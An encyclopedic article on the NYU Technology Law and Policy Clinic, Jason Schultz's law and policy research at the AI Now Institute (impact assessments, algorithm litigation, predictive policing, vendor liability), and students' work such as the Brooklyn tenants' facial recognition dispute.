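# The NYU Technology Law and Policy Clinic and the AI Now Institute

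## How the clinic and AI Now came to be connected

The Technology Law and Policy Clinic at New York University (NYU) School of Law is a course in which students, supervised by lawyers, do free legal work for real clients. The AI Now Institute studies the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at NYU in 2017, and the institute says it became independent in mid-2022. The clinic and AI Now were separate bodies at the university, linked mainly by Jason Schultz, who directed the clinic and also led AI Now's work on law and policy.

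### The clinic and its director

Law schools in the United States borrowed the word "clinic" from medicine. Students learn by handling real people's and organisations' problems under a qualified lawyer, who is responsible for the result. NYU's clinic lasts one semester, is worth six credits and doesn't require a technical degree. According to NYU Law's *NYU Technology Law & Policy Clinic*, about half the students work on cases that the teachers and a partner organisation are already handling. The other half represent individuals, nonprofits and other public interest clients, mostly on intellectual property matters such as patents and copyright.

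The clinic is a programme of Washington Square Legal Services, a not-for-profit corporation affiliated with the law school. In practice it is a small law office as well as a course, and its students owe its clients the same duties that lawyers do. NYU Law keeps the clinic distinct from the Engelberg Center on Innovation Law & Policy, a research centre that Schultz co-directs and that shares some of the clinic's teachers.

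NYU Law's page for the clinic lists 2012 as its founding year, but current and former students gathered for its tenth anniversary on 10 November 2023. According to NYU Law's *Introducing Jason Schultz*, Schultz began the clinic as a visiting professor in the autumn of 2012. He joined the permanent faculty as the clinic's director in the autumn of 2013, and the anniversary probably counts from then. NYU Law's *Technology Law and Policy Clinic celebrates 10 years of cutting-edge legal work* reports that at the anniversary Schultz recalled meeting a group of NYU students who were petitioning for a technology clinic, as he had done when he was a law student at Berkeley.

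Before NYU, Schultz worked mostly on patents and copyright. He graduated from law school at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2000, clerked for a federal judge in Oakland and litigated for technology companies at the firm Fish & Richardson. From 2003 to 2007 he was a senior staff attorney at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, where he founded the Patent Busting Project. He then returned to Berkeley to teach and direct its Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic (NYU Law, *Jason Schultz to join Law School faculty*, 2013). He and his co-director, Jennifer Urban, devised the Defensive Patent License, whose members let one another use their patents for free and promise not to sue one another except in self-defence.

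Little of this relates to AI. The closest is a conference on social media and criminal justice that Schultz proposed in 2009 to Erin Murphy, then a fellow teacher at Berkeley. It produced a booklet of best practices that public defenders across California adopted. At NYU, Schultz also brought in lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as partners, so the clinic's work included civil liberties from its early days.

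### "Big Data and Due Process"

Schultz and Crawford worked together before AI Now existed. In 2013, four years before she founded AI Now at NYU, Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research and a senior fellow at NYU's Information Law Institute. That October, she and Schultz circulated a working paper on a problem that neither patent nor copyright law could address.

*Big Data and Due Process* (Crawford and Schultz, 2013) starts with the retail chain Target, which was revealed in 2012 to be predicting which customers were pregnant and sending them advertising based on those predictions. Target inferred the pregnancies from purchases instead of collecting the information directly, so privacy law's rules on notice and consent for collecting personal data did not cover the inference. Crawford and Schultz called this a "predictive privacy harm". It can occur when the prediction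 is right, because it exposes something intimate, or when it is wrong, because a false label can still lead to someone being denied a loan or a job.

Their remedy borrows from due process, the constitutional rule that a US government body must give people notice and a chance to contest the decision before it takes away their liberty or property. Crawford and Schultz took Judge Henry Friendly's 1975 list of eleven elements of a fair hearing and asked which would suit decisions that companies make from data. They kept the unbiased tribunal, the right to know the evidence, the record, the statement of reasons and judicial review. They had doubts about including the right to call witnesses, because it would be cumbersome. They also kept notice, but it would tell a person what a company is about to do to her, whereas existing privacy rules tell her what data it is gathering. She could then audit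 the data behind that decision. She would get more process for more serious or stigmatising decisions, with health and policing near the top of the scale and advertising near the bottom. The outside reviewer would check only the procedure, not the result.

The constitutional rule binds governments, not shops, so this is an analogy, and lawmakers would have to create the right. One of the article's own examples also shows a practical difficulty. The Fair Housing Act forbids a landlord to print an advertisement that excludes, for example, women. But a landlord with a predictive model can show the advertisement only to the people the model selects, without printing any exclusion. The people it passes over never learn that there was a decision, so a right to contest decisions is of little use to them unless somebody has a duty to tell them.

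The *Boston College Law Review* published the article on 29 January 2014, and Crawford and Schultz (2014) kept the proposal for a right to "procedural data due process" in that version. The article was their own work rather than a clinic project, and AI Now did not yet exist. Schultz later wrote about the same subject in his publications for the institute.

### The White House and the symposium of 2016

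Schultz took leave from the law school and on 2 November 2015 joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the US president on science. NYU Law announced the move in *Jason Schultz joins White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2015). He was senior adviser on intellectual property and innovation to Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer. The Engelberg Center's biography, *Jason M. Schultz*, places the leave in the academic year 2016–2017, but the NYU Law notice is better evidence for when it began because the school posted it eight days after he started.

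Schultz's job at first focused on patents and digital copyright. By September 2016, when he described it in NYU Law's *DC Dispatch* (2016), it also included AI, data discrimination and the use of data science in criminal justice. He had helped put together a White House report on big data and civil rights with Smith, DJ Patil (the chief data scientist) and Cecilia Muñoz (the head of the Domestic Policy Council). The report's subject was close to that of his article with Crawford.

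In the same period, "AI Now" began as the name of a symposium, which the White House and the Information Law Institute presented at NYU's Skirball Center on 7 July 2016. It was the last of four public workshops on AI that the Obama administration held that year. Crawford co-chaired it with Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research group, as NYU Law reported in *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016). Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* lists their employers, Microsoft Research and Google Open Research, as supporters. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts spent the day in a closed workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, then joined a free public programme in the evening. The organisers confined the discussion to the next five to ten years. Crawford told the audience that one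 of the questions was "who gets to decide how these systems work". GeekWire reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Google DeepMind, speaking about health data, pointed to an independent panel that reviewed the company's work in Britain and to British privacy rules that were stricter than American ones.

Schultz has no documented part in the symposium, although his office was one of the organisers, he was working there at the time, and AI was among his subjects. Neither NYU Law nor the AI Now Institute mentions him in its account of the event, and *DC Dispatch*, which appeared less than two months later, does not mention the symposium. The event is connected to the earlier article through Crawford and to NYU through the Information Law Institute.

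A second symposium followed in 2017 at the MIT Media Lab, when the organisers still called themselves the AI Now Initiative. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017), law was one of three headings that year, alongside research and policy, and the emphasis was on basic rights and liberties. Law had not been among the four headings in 2016. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) listed four authors and two editors that October, but Schultz was not yet among them.

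### The launch at NYU

NYU celebrated the launch of the AI Now Institute on 15 November 2017. Its founders still worked for companies whose products fell within the institute's subject, Crawford as a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker as head of the Open Research group at Google. Both had just joined the faculty of the Department of Technology, Culture and Society at NYU's Tandon School of Engineering. The institute's leaders were therefore based in the engineering school rather than the law school, which ran the clinics.

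NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* lists six parts of the university that supported the institute: the Tandon School; the Stern School of Business; the School of Law; the Center for Data Science; the Steinhardt School of Culture, Education, and Human Development; and the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences. The research themes were civil rights, biased data, safety and infrastructure, and labour and automation. Whittaker said that the ACLU and other civil society groups would help the institute understand the communities that AI affects most. The clinic already worked independently with ACLU lawyers, so the ACLU was a partner of both bodies. The institute's advisory board also had strong legal expertise. Its members included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a justice of the California Supreme Court, and Sherrilyn Ifill, who headed the NAACP Legal Defense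 Fund.

AI Now's partner in this was the law school, not the clinic. NYU Tandon named the School of Law among the six supporters and did not mention the clinic. In a May 2019 piece, NYU Law described a "close partnership" with AI Now and gave examples: a paper on predictive policing, public comments on a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania, a workshop on the Trump administration's use of data to target immigrants, and an event about the labour and materials behind the Amazon Echo. It presented none of them as clinic work. AI Now's partner on the sentencing comments was the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, a different part of the law school. The piece identified Schultz as a professor, and he directed law students who wanted to get involved to AI Now's research.

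Partners pursue a research programme together, whereas a clinic's students act as an organisation's lawyers on a matter it brings to them. An institute can therefore be a clinic's client without being its research partner.

### Who held which post

Schultz has directed the clinic since 2013, except during his time at the White House. NYU Law called him AI Now's "research lead for law and policy" in *Closing Statements*, an interview that followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, while an undated NYU profile gives his title there as "Area Lead in Law & Policy". Neither source gives start or end dates, but he held the post by about 2018. In September 2019, he still listed both affiliations on the title page of Richardson, Schultz and Southerland (2019), *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report*.

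Rashida Richardson, a lawyer who came from the ACLU's New York affiliate, was AI Now's director of policy research from April 2018 to October 2020. According to her CV, she was also an adjunct professor at NYU Law from January to July 2020, but she taught a seminar on innovation externships, not the clinic.

Vincent Southerland now directs the Criminal Defense and Re-entry Clinic, which is unconnected to Schultz's clinic. A former public defender, he became the first executive director of the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law in February 2017, and NYU Law now lists him as the Center's faculty director. Justia's directory entry, *Vincent M. Southerland*, lists him as an adjunct professor from September 2019 to July 2021, before he took a full-time faculty post. On the 2019 report, he listed AI Now as his second affiliation, after the Center.

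Amanda Levendowski and Esha Bhandari both taught in the clinic. Levendowski co-taught it before moving to Georgetown University, where she is the founding director of a clinic that started in 2019, so her NYU teaching had ended by about then. Georgetown's *Amanda Levendowski* lists the Engelberg Center and the Information Law Institute as her other NYU affiliations, but not AI Now.

Bhandari is an ACLU lawyer who taught at the clinic as an adjunct. The only available start date is January 2023, from *Esha Bhandari* on The Org, a business directory and a weak source for this. If that date is right, she started after AI Now had left the university. The ACLU's *Esha Bhandari* still listed her as co-teaching the clinic in 2025, but by 2026 it described that role in the past tense. Her colleague Nate Freed Wessler, a deputy director of the ACLU's Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project, is now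 an adjunct professor there, according to NYU Law's *Technology Law & Policy Clinic Team*.

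## Jason Schultz's law and policy research at AI Now

At AI Now, Schultz worked mostly on government agencies' purchases of software to help decide who gets home care, which teachers keep their jobs and where police patrol. The people affected often could not find out how the software worked. He had already written about data and due process with Crawford, and they noted in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) that he had also belonged to the White House AI policy team and contributed to some of its reports.

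Schultz published this research under his own name, not the clinic's, and always with colleagues from the institute. *AI Now Report 2018*, the institute's annual report, also lists him among its ten authors (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018).

### Algorithmic impact assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment is a public review that an agency carries out before it uses an automated decision system, which is software that replaces or assists a human decision. In April 2018, Dillon Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker proposed a procedure for these reviews in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. One of their main models was US environmental law, which requires federal agencies to study a project's effects in advance. Parts of the proposal had precedents. Seattle already required city agencies to disclose their surveillance tools, and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst had proposed impact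 statements for predictive policing.

Teacher evaluation is one of the report's examples. Suppose a school district wants to buy a program that scores teachers by their pupils' test results. Before signing a contract, the district publishes its definition of an automated decision system, which here would cover any statistical model that rates a teacher's performance. The definition has to cover the scoring program without also covering the spell-checker on an official's computer. It also has to cover more than code, because bias can come from the training data or from how an official interprets a score.

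The district then discloses the program's purpose, reach, rules for use and timetable. Next it assesses whether the scores could be wrong or treat some teachers unfairly, and how it would address any unfairness. It should talk to the teachers at this stage, before any formal consultation, and might explain how they could appeal a score.

The agency also needs a plan for letting outside researchers examine the program, for example within six months of its introduction. For many systems, researchers would need only the inputs, the outputs and basic facts about the algorithm, not the source code, but Reisman and colleagues expected that agencies would often have to supply training data or past decisions too. A public log would show who had access and why, and the researchers would publish their findings.

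The district takes public comments on these documents, all at once or one at a time. If it has concealed a system or overlooked a serious harm, and doesn't correct the problem after the comments, teachers can complain to an oversight body or go to court. A successful challenge could stop the district from using the program. The authors feared that without a way to challenge the district, agencies would treat the assessment as a formality. The process repeats on a schedule, perhaps every two years, with a light update if nothing important has changed. European data protection law also requires impact assessments, but organisations don't share them with the public, and outside researchers have no built-in role.

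Reisman and colleagues expected problems with trade secrets, since a vendor that claims secrecy for everything leaves the public with little to review. They argued that a system's existence, the reason for buying it and the agency's own assessment are unlikely to be trade secrets. For other information, they said an agency could, before signing a contract, require vendors to waive secrecy over tests of accuracy and of unequal effects on different groups, and treat a refusal as a warning, though this works only if the agency is willing to reject the vendor.

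They also worried that outside auditing could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and the communities they work with, and that auditors paid by an agency might go easy on it. They suggested an independent oversight office or a fund to pay external auditors, either of which a government would have to fund.

An agency can also complete an assessment and still miss the harm. In Corpus Christi, Texas, an environmental assessment for a highway did not predict that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and the residents won a settlement worth millions of dollars. Reisman and colleagues cited this case themselves as a reason to consult the people affected.

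At an AI Now workshop in 2019, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, a professor at Arizona State University and an expert witness against teacher-scoring systems, advised lawyers to treat any mention of an "internal" audit by a government agency as a red flag and to push for outside testing. Her advice applies to the self-assessment at the centre of the framework, although she was not addressing the framework itself. The plan for outside researchers only partly answers this concern, since they would normally get access only after the agency had started using the system.

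By the end of that year, Crawford and Schultz wrote more bluntly that few if any technical and regulatory proposals had produced adequate accountability, because the proposals did not address structural problems or governments lacked the will to adopt them. They cited the 2018 framework in that passage and looked to the courts for accountability instead.

### The *Litigating Algorithms* workshops

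Schultz spent two summers hearing from lawyers who were suing over systems already in use. In June 2018, AI Now, the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law and the Electronic Frontier Foundation brought lawyers, social scientists and technical experts to NYU Law to compare cases. AI Now's *Litigating Algorithms*, published that September, summarizes the day. Schultz moderated the session on Houston, in which Martha Owen, the lead lawyer for the teachers' union, explained how her side had based a constitutional claim on a vendor's secrecy.

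The Houston school district first used its scoring system to award bonuses, and later to punish teachers whose pupils did badly on standardised tests. When union members asked to examine the software, they learned that its algorithms and code were the property of the vendor, a private company called SAS Institute. During the lawsuit, SAS allowed one expert to look at the system. According to Crawford and Schultz, the expert had to work in the company's office, on the company's laptop, taking notes with pen and paper, and still could not interpret the system.

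SAS's secrecy about its software strengthened the teachers' case against the district. A public employee's job can count as property, which due process protects. The teachers had no real chance to contest their scores, because SAS would not reveal its calculations to them or even to the district. In 2017 a federal court allowed the due process claim to go to trial, finding that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The district settled that October and stopped using the software.

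The teachers won on procedure, so the court did not have to decide at trial whether the scores were accurate. SAS was not a defendant and owed the teachers nothing. Two years later, Amrein-Beardsley reported that most of the teacher-scoring systems challenged in court had been defeated, but that SAS was working with the World Bank to sell its version abroad.

Schultz again moderated the opening session of the 2019 workshop, "You Won! Now What?" In their September 2019 report on the litigation, Richardson and colleagues described what had happened in Idaho and Arkansas since lawyers won challenges to cuts in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

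In Arkansas, a nurse used to visit each disabled person on the programme and recommend up to 8 hours of care a day. In 2016 the state replaced the nurse's judgement with an algorithm, and most people could then get no more than 5 hours. Crawford and Schultz gave the example of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with washing and using the toilet. Her care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, and the assessor who typed in her answers could not tell her why. The plaintiffs' side learned that the system had failed to account properly for cerebral palsy only after examining the code and its documentation.

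Legal Aid of Arkansas won after nearly three years, and the courts struck down the algorithm. In October 2018 the state announced a new assessment, which it said used "tiering logic", avoiding the word "algorithm". Nurses regained a little discretion over hours, and the state protected some of the most severely disabled people from cuts. But about 30 per cent of the people on the programme then failed their latest assessment and became ineligible. According to their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, only the assessment tool had changed, not the eligibility rules or his clients' conditions. Some people appealed, and due process required the state to keep their hours at the old level while they waited. The state failed to do so, and Legal Aid had to sue again.

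Idaho's case went better at first. The ACLU of Idaho forced the state to disclose the formula that set each disabled adult's budget, and the court found the formula unconstitutionally arbitrary. Under the settlement, people received the highest amount that the existing tool allowed while the state built a replacement. The state also had to consult people on the programme during that work and pay to train lawyers to handle appeals. Those consultations uncovered faults in services and rates that had little to do with the formula. The state then asked for another five years. The ACLU agreed on condition that new applicants got the same protection as existing ones, but the state refused, and the two sides were still in court in September 2019.

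Ritchie Eppink, the ACLU's lawyer, had begun to wonder whether he should have challenged automated budgeting itself, not just Idaho's version of it. The automated decisions had corrected some officials' biases and reinforced others, and had raised some people's budgets and slashed others'.

The Idaho ruling helped people elsewhere. When Disability Rights Oregon sued over a similar cut, it found that the state had written a 30 per cent reduction in everyone's hours into its assessment tool. The state had no legal justification and the Idaho precedent was against it, so it quickly agreed to restore the hours.

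These accounts come from the plaintiffs' side, and the workshop's participant list includes no state agency that could have answered them. The 30 per cent figure for Arkansas comes from De Liban's presentation. Still, court orders can confirm the main sequence, in which a state loses one tool and replaces it with another. Richardson and colleagues advised lawyers to judge success by whether the agency itself changes.

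A ruling in Washington, D.C., had even less lasting effect. Public defenders persuaded a judge to reject a risk assessment that had labelled a boy as likely to be violent, after finding that the evidence for it consisted of an unpublished master's thesis and a study more than twenty years old. The ruling applied only to that boy. The judge later rotated to another court, and his successors kept ordering the same assessment over defence lawyers' objections. AI Now had taken a different approach in November 2018, when it commented on Pennsylvania's sentencing tool.

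### Police records and predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. If officers made unlawful stops or planted evidence, the records reflect that misconduct. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) asked how often police departments with a proven history of misconduct had such software. The *New York University Law Review* published the article that spring.

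"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions", a paper Schultz co-wrote, used public documents to identify thirteen jurisdictions where police were using or developing predictive software while under an official investigation, a settlement monitored by a federal court or a similar agreement over corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. They included New York, Chicago, Baltimore, Seattle and Ferguson, Missouri. In nine of the thirteen, records from the period of misconduct were available to train or inform the software. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

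Police departments and vendors disclosed so little that Richardson and colleagues could seldom draw a "straight line" from tainted records to a particular system. Showing that such records were available to a system is a weaker finding than showing that the system used them. The paper's three case studies vary in strength.

Chicago is the strongest example. From 2012, its police used some version of a list that ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The variables included earlier arrests, whether or not they led to a conviction. The US Justice Department had found a pattern of unconstitutional conduct by the force in records from 2011 to 2016. When the list became public, it included 398,684 people, and 56 per cent of Black men under thirty in the city had a score. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, evaluated an early version and found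 that it had not reduced gun violence.

In New Orleans the evidence is less direct. City presentations indicate that software from Palantir, a data analysis company, drew on police reports and on the cards officers fill in after stopping someone, and that it singled out young Black men, the same group the police had unlawfully targeted. The authors accepted that there could be other explanations. In Maricopa County, Arizona, they found no sign that the sheriff's office had predictive software. Neighbouring cities had it, and some shared data with the sheriff, but there was no evidence that his records had reached their systems.

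The study's thirteen places were chosen because of police misconduct, so the finding of nine out of thirteen can't be generalized to police departments as a whole. The study also had no comparison group of departments with clean records, and it did not test any program's forecasts. It shows that the ingredients for biased predictions were present together in nine places, and it makes a good case that police in Chicago combined them.

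Some people who work on these systems think the data can be repaired. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, a researcher on predictive policing, argued in 2018 that it was better to detect and correct bias in police data than to reject the data outright. The vendor PredPol left out drug and traffic offences because officers have so much discretion over them. Richardson and colleagues replied that officers also use discretion in deciding whether an incident counts as a crime at all, and that residents' prejudices affect whom they report. The Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. Nobody noticed until 2015, and a vendor would have had difficulty spotting this from the data alone.

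Their most practical finding was that none of the legal agreements restricted the use of records from the unlawful period, although most of the jurisdictions had promised some reform of how they collected and reviewed data. A department could therefore change its behaviour completely and still feed the old records into new software. The authors proposed that future agreements limit or forbid this.

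### Vendors and the Constitution

In the benefits and teachers' cases, the plaintiffs sued the government, which the Constitution binds, and did not sue the vendors. In the *Columbia Law Review* in December 2019, Crawford and Schultz argued that courts should sometimes treat vendors as part of the government. Their earlier article had called for a new right against companies, but this one relied on a doctrine that American courts already use.

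Under the state action doctrine, a private party can be liable for violating constitutional rights if it performs a function that traditionally belongs to the state alone, if the state compels or strongly encourages its conduct, or if it acts jointly with officials. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 1988 to a private doctor whom North Carolina had hired to treat prisoners. The state owed the prisoners medical care and they could not get it elsewhere, so the doctor took on the state's constitutional duty when he took the job. In 1982, by contrast, the Court held that private nursing homes' decisions to move patients were not state action, because doctors made the decisions, even though they recorded them on a form the state had written.

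Crawford and Schultz thought that some AI vendors were more like the prison doctor. A company that sells an agency a system for deciding who has committed fraud supplies the reasoning behind the decision, not just a tool like a word processor. They thought the case for liability was strongest where the agency cannot explain or repair the system, since an injunction against a school district, for example, is of limited use if only the company can fix the error. The case was also strong where no other law reaches the vendor, or where answering the constitutional question requires information that the vendor keeps as a trade secret.

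Their main example was a $47 million system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to search unemployment records for discrepancies. It sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to accounts they no longer used, and automatically made a fraud finding against anyone who did not reply within ten days. Steve Gray, who ran a law clinic for unemployed people at the University of Michigan, testified in 2017 that the system had made more than 22,000 fraud findings and that 93 per cent of them were wrong.

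Some of the people accused sued three companies that had worked on the software. SAS, one of the three, said it was only an independent contractor. The federal trial court held that SAS could plausibly be a state actor because its contract made it responsible for testing the system, correcting defects and maintaining it. In the same decision, the court dismissed all claims against SAS and another of the companies under Michigan's negligence and product liability law, which left only the constitutional claims against them.

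The ruling is limited as precedent because the court was deciding a motion to dismiss and had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The doctrine itself is a bigger obstacle because very few functions belong exclusively to the state. In June 2019 the Supreme Court held that running public access television channels was not one of them, even for a company that New York City had chosen for the job. Crawford and Schultz conceded that the courts have no single test.

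Crawford and Schultz also conceded that their argument depends heavily on whether the software decides or merely advises. If an official keeps real discretion, the vendor can say that it sold a tool and somebody else made the decision. That defence was barely available for Michigan's system, but they accepted that their argument was weaker for sentencing tools, because a judge can ignore the score. The judges in Washington who kept admitting the discredited risk assessment said that they would give it "appropriate weight", which is the kind of discretion that would protect its maker.

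## What students contributed

The clinic's students worked for clients, and most of their work has never been made public, unlike Schultz's research for AI Now, which carries his name. Enoch Ajayi is the clearest documented example of a student who worked for AI Now. He helped with a letter for a group of Brooklyn tenants.

### How students got their cases

According to NYU Law, each student spends the semester on one or two projects, about half of them on a partner organisation's cases and the rest for the clinic's own clients. Former students described some of these projects in a panel at the clinic's tenth anniversary, recorded for the Engelberg Center's *TLP@10*. Patrick Holvey worked with an ACLU lawyer on the trademark case of the band the Slants, which reached the Supreme Court. Charlotte Slaiman and her partner wrote a brief in Oracle's lawsuit against Google for their client, the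 Electronic Frontier Foundation, and persuaded computer scientists to sign it.

Lawyers and the students they supervise generally have to keep a client's information confidential unless the client agrees to release it. Court filings are usually public, but advice, draft contracts and research memos usually stay with the client. Lawsuits can also be sealed. In *Leading Edge*, a set of interviews that NYU Law published in September 2019, two students told Barker about their attempt to unseal a ruling on whether the Justice Department could make Facebook break the encryption on Messenger calls. They lost in the district court and appealed. Because the whole proceeding was under seal, they did not know what the government had argued against their motion.

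AI Now may therefore have brought the clinic other work that nobody has described.

### The letter for the Brooklyn tenants

Ajayi, of the class of 2020, took the clinic in his second year and told Barker that AI Now was one of his clients. He worked on a letter supporting tenants who were fighting their landlord's plan for a facial recognition system. He did not name the building.

Ajayi was almost certainly describing Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised complex of about 700 apartments in Brownsville, Brooklyn. *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord’s Application* (2019), by the tenants' lawyers at Legal Services NYC, lists AI Now among the groups and researchers who had sent letters of support. The lawyers said 90 per cent of the tenants were people of colour and 80 per cent were women, which fits Ajayi's description. He could have meant few other disputes, since CityLab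 (2019) called this the first visible opposition in New York City to such technology in housing. The lawyers did not say who drafted AI Now's letter, so Ajayi's part in it rests on his own account.

In July 2018 the landlord, Nelson Management Group, asked Homes and Community Renewal, the state agency that oversees rent-stabilised housing, for permission to use facial recognition. It needed permission because the technology counted as a change in service, according to Gothamist's *Brooklyn landlord does about face facial recognition plan*. Tenants heard about the application that autumn from the agency, not from the landlord.

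Several tenants then handed out flyers in a lobby. Within days they received letters warning that they could be fined for loitering, along with pictures of themselves from the building's ordinary security cameras, marked with their apartment numbers and the time. Amnesty International's *Facial Recognition Threatens Your Human Rights* calls the warning legally wrong and an act of intimidation. Hundreds of tenants wrote to the agency to object. In February 2019 the landlord sent a security representative to explain the system, but the tenants said he could not answer basic questions about its accuracy or who would have access to their data.

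On 1 May 2019, Legal Services NYC announced a formal opposition. CityLab reported that it was on behalf of 134 residents. The lawyers asked for a hearing and for the agency to reject the application.

Much of their case was about privacy. Nelson had argued that biometric data was the same as a photograph. The lawyers cited the agency's decisions on electronic key fobs, which had barred landlords from keeping confidential information such as Social Security numbers in the fob database, and argued that a database of faces was a greater intrusion. They also cited a rule that landlords must offer rent-stabilised tenants a renewal lease on the same terms as the old one, and argued that making tenants and their guests hand over face data would be a new term. There was little law on facial recognition in housing, but these arguments gave the agency grounds to refuse under rules it already enforced.

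The lawyers also argued that errors could lock people out of their homes. Brooklyn Eagle's *Brownsville tenants say facial recognition tech is a ploy for gentrification* (2019) reports that tenants cited Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who had found that some systems got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 35 per cent of the time. Guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching her face to one on file, so the figure is a reason to be suspicious of the proposed system, StoneLock, but doesn't show how often it would have failed.

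Knickerbocker Village, an affordable housing complex in Manhattan, is a closer comparison. It had used facial recognition since 2013, and *The Dangers of Facial Recognition Technology in Subsidized Housing* (Ewert, 2023) reports that residents often had to move around in front of the camera or wait for someone to let them in. The evidence is anecdotal and concerns a different installation, but this is the failure the Brownsville tenants feared.

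A vendor could answer the objection about errors by building a more accurate system, but that wouldn't resolve the objection about privacy. As Ewert pointed out, an accurate system would still let landlords and police track tenants. Richardson, speaking for AI Now in the lawyers' announcement, raised both objections. Opponents also differed on the remedy. Ewert wanted to abolish the technology in subsidised housing, or at least regulate it heavily. The New York Civil Liberties Union's *In Opposition of Facial Recognition Technology in Residential Buildings* would have allowed it for tenants who gave informed consent and opted in.

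Nelson Management said its only aim was residents' safety. The tenants replied that they already had a guard, cameras running all day and key fobs, and that the landlord had not identified a security problem. They suspected he wanted to attract richer tenants. Ajayi also said the landlord had specifically chosen the only one of his buildings where most residents were women and people of colour. The lawyers' figures support Ajayi's description of the residents, but they do not cover the landlord's other properties or show why he chose this one.

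In November 2019 Robert Nelson, the company's president, came unexpectedly to a tenants' town hall and said he was cancelling the plan (The Real Deal, *Brooklyn landlord nixes plans to use facial recognition software*, 2019). The next day he announced that the company would withdraw its application. The agency therefore never issued a ruling that tenants elsewhere could have relied on. Fabian Rogers, one of the tenants' leaders, called the announcement a "great half step" and looked to a state bill that would ban facial recognition in homes. In May 2024 the privacy group EPIC (2024) was still calling for legislation to stop landlords from collecting biometric data.

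It is impossible to say how much AI Now's letter mattered. The New York Civil Liberties Union and Buolamwini, among others, also sent letters, and the tenants had been organising for months before any were filed. Nelson thanked "residents and stakeholders" for their feedback without saying what had changed his mind. But Tranae' Moran, who led the campaign with Rogers, wrote in *Atlantic Plaza Towers Tenants Won a Halt to Facial Recognition* (2020) that it had helped to have data scientists explain the technology's behaviour and errors.

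AI Now kept working with the tenants' leaders. Moran and Rogers founded the OceanHill-Brownsville Alliance, which joined AI Now and two other groups to create Landlord Tech Watch, a website about the surveillance and screening tools that landlords use. *Landlord Technologies of Gentrification*, by McElroy, Vergerio and Garcia-Salazar, does not include the clinic in its list of the project's partners.

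### Dillon Reisman's path

Dillon Reisman worked on AI Now's research before he joined the clinic. He was a computer scientist with a background in data privacy when he worked with Schultz, and he was the first author of the April 2018 report on algorithmic impact assessments. He had not yet started law school, so the report was not student work. At the anniversary, he said Schultz was a large part of why he chose NYU Law.

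Reisman took the clinic in the spring of 2020. One of his projects was an amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case) for the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania. The court was considering a report by a special master (a court-appointed investigator) on pretrial risk assessment tools, which score how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be rearrested before trial. The brief argued that these tools raised problems of racial and age bias.

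Reisman said he drafted it for nonprofits but did not name them. AI Now had shown an interest in the subject in 2018, when it criticised a different Pennsylvania tool, one for sentencing, but that doesn't mean it was a client in this case.

Reisman spent less of his semester on the brief than on two others about public access to court records. One, for the ACLU, involved Facebook and national security. The other concerned a patent lawsuit in which he thought excessive secrecy was helping a company that made its money by suing over patents. He had not come to the clinic for intellectual property, and was struck that both cases involved the same problem of secrecy.

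After law school, Reisman proposed a two-year fellowship to the ACLU of New Jersey on Medicaid, due process and the algorithms that states use to allot care. He had studied the subject as a student and had already met lawyers working on it. The organisation later kept him on as a staff attorney. He also worked there on an amicus brief in *State v. Arteaga*, a robbery case in which facial recognition had identified the suspect. The New Jersey appeals court ruled on what information about the technology the defence could obtain. Reisman believed it was the first appellate ruling in the country on that question.

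He credited the clinic and the people around it with making jobs like his possible. His research had already interested him in algorithms, but he had not known that there were legal jobs in that area. In the clinic he met lawyers who already did that kind of work.

### Names in the acknowledgements

AI Now also thanked people with links to the law school in its publications. These acknowledgements show that someone helped, but not whether they did so as a clinic student, a paid research assistant or a friend. Schultz had pointed law students towards AI Now's research, so the clinic was not their only way to get involved in that research.

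The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit* (2018) is a handbook for lawyers and campaigners who want to find out which automated decision systems a government uses and challenge them. It contains a guide to public records requests (including a model request), a list of systems by field, and a glossary. It also explains why people can disagree about whether a pretrial risk score is fair. One test is whether "high risk" means the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. Another is whether the score makes mistakes about both groups at similar rates. If the groups' rearrest rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, no score can pass both tests.

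The toolkit's most practical part is a set of terms for agencies to include in vendor contracts. A vendor would have to get approval for each data set it used, disclose possible sources of bias, and test accuracy for different groups on data it had not used to build the system. It would also give up the right to sue researchers for auditing the system, and help the agency carry out an algorithmic impact assessment.

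A law student could do this sort of work, and AI Now thanked an Olivia Zhu for "feedback and contributions". Someone of that name was in NYU Law's class of 2020, so she was probably in her second year when the toolkit came out. She may well be the same person, but nothing beyond the name confirms it. Barker interviewed the law student about her research on phone hacking and robocalls at NYU's Center for Cybersecurity. The interview does not mention AI Now or the clinic, although other students in the same article talked about their clinic work.

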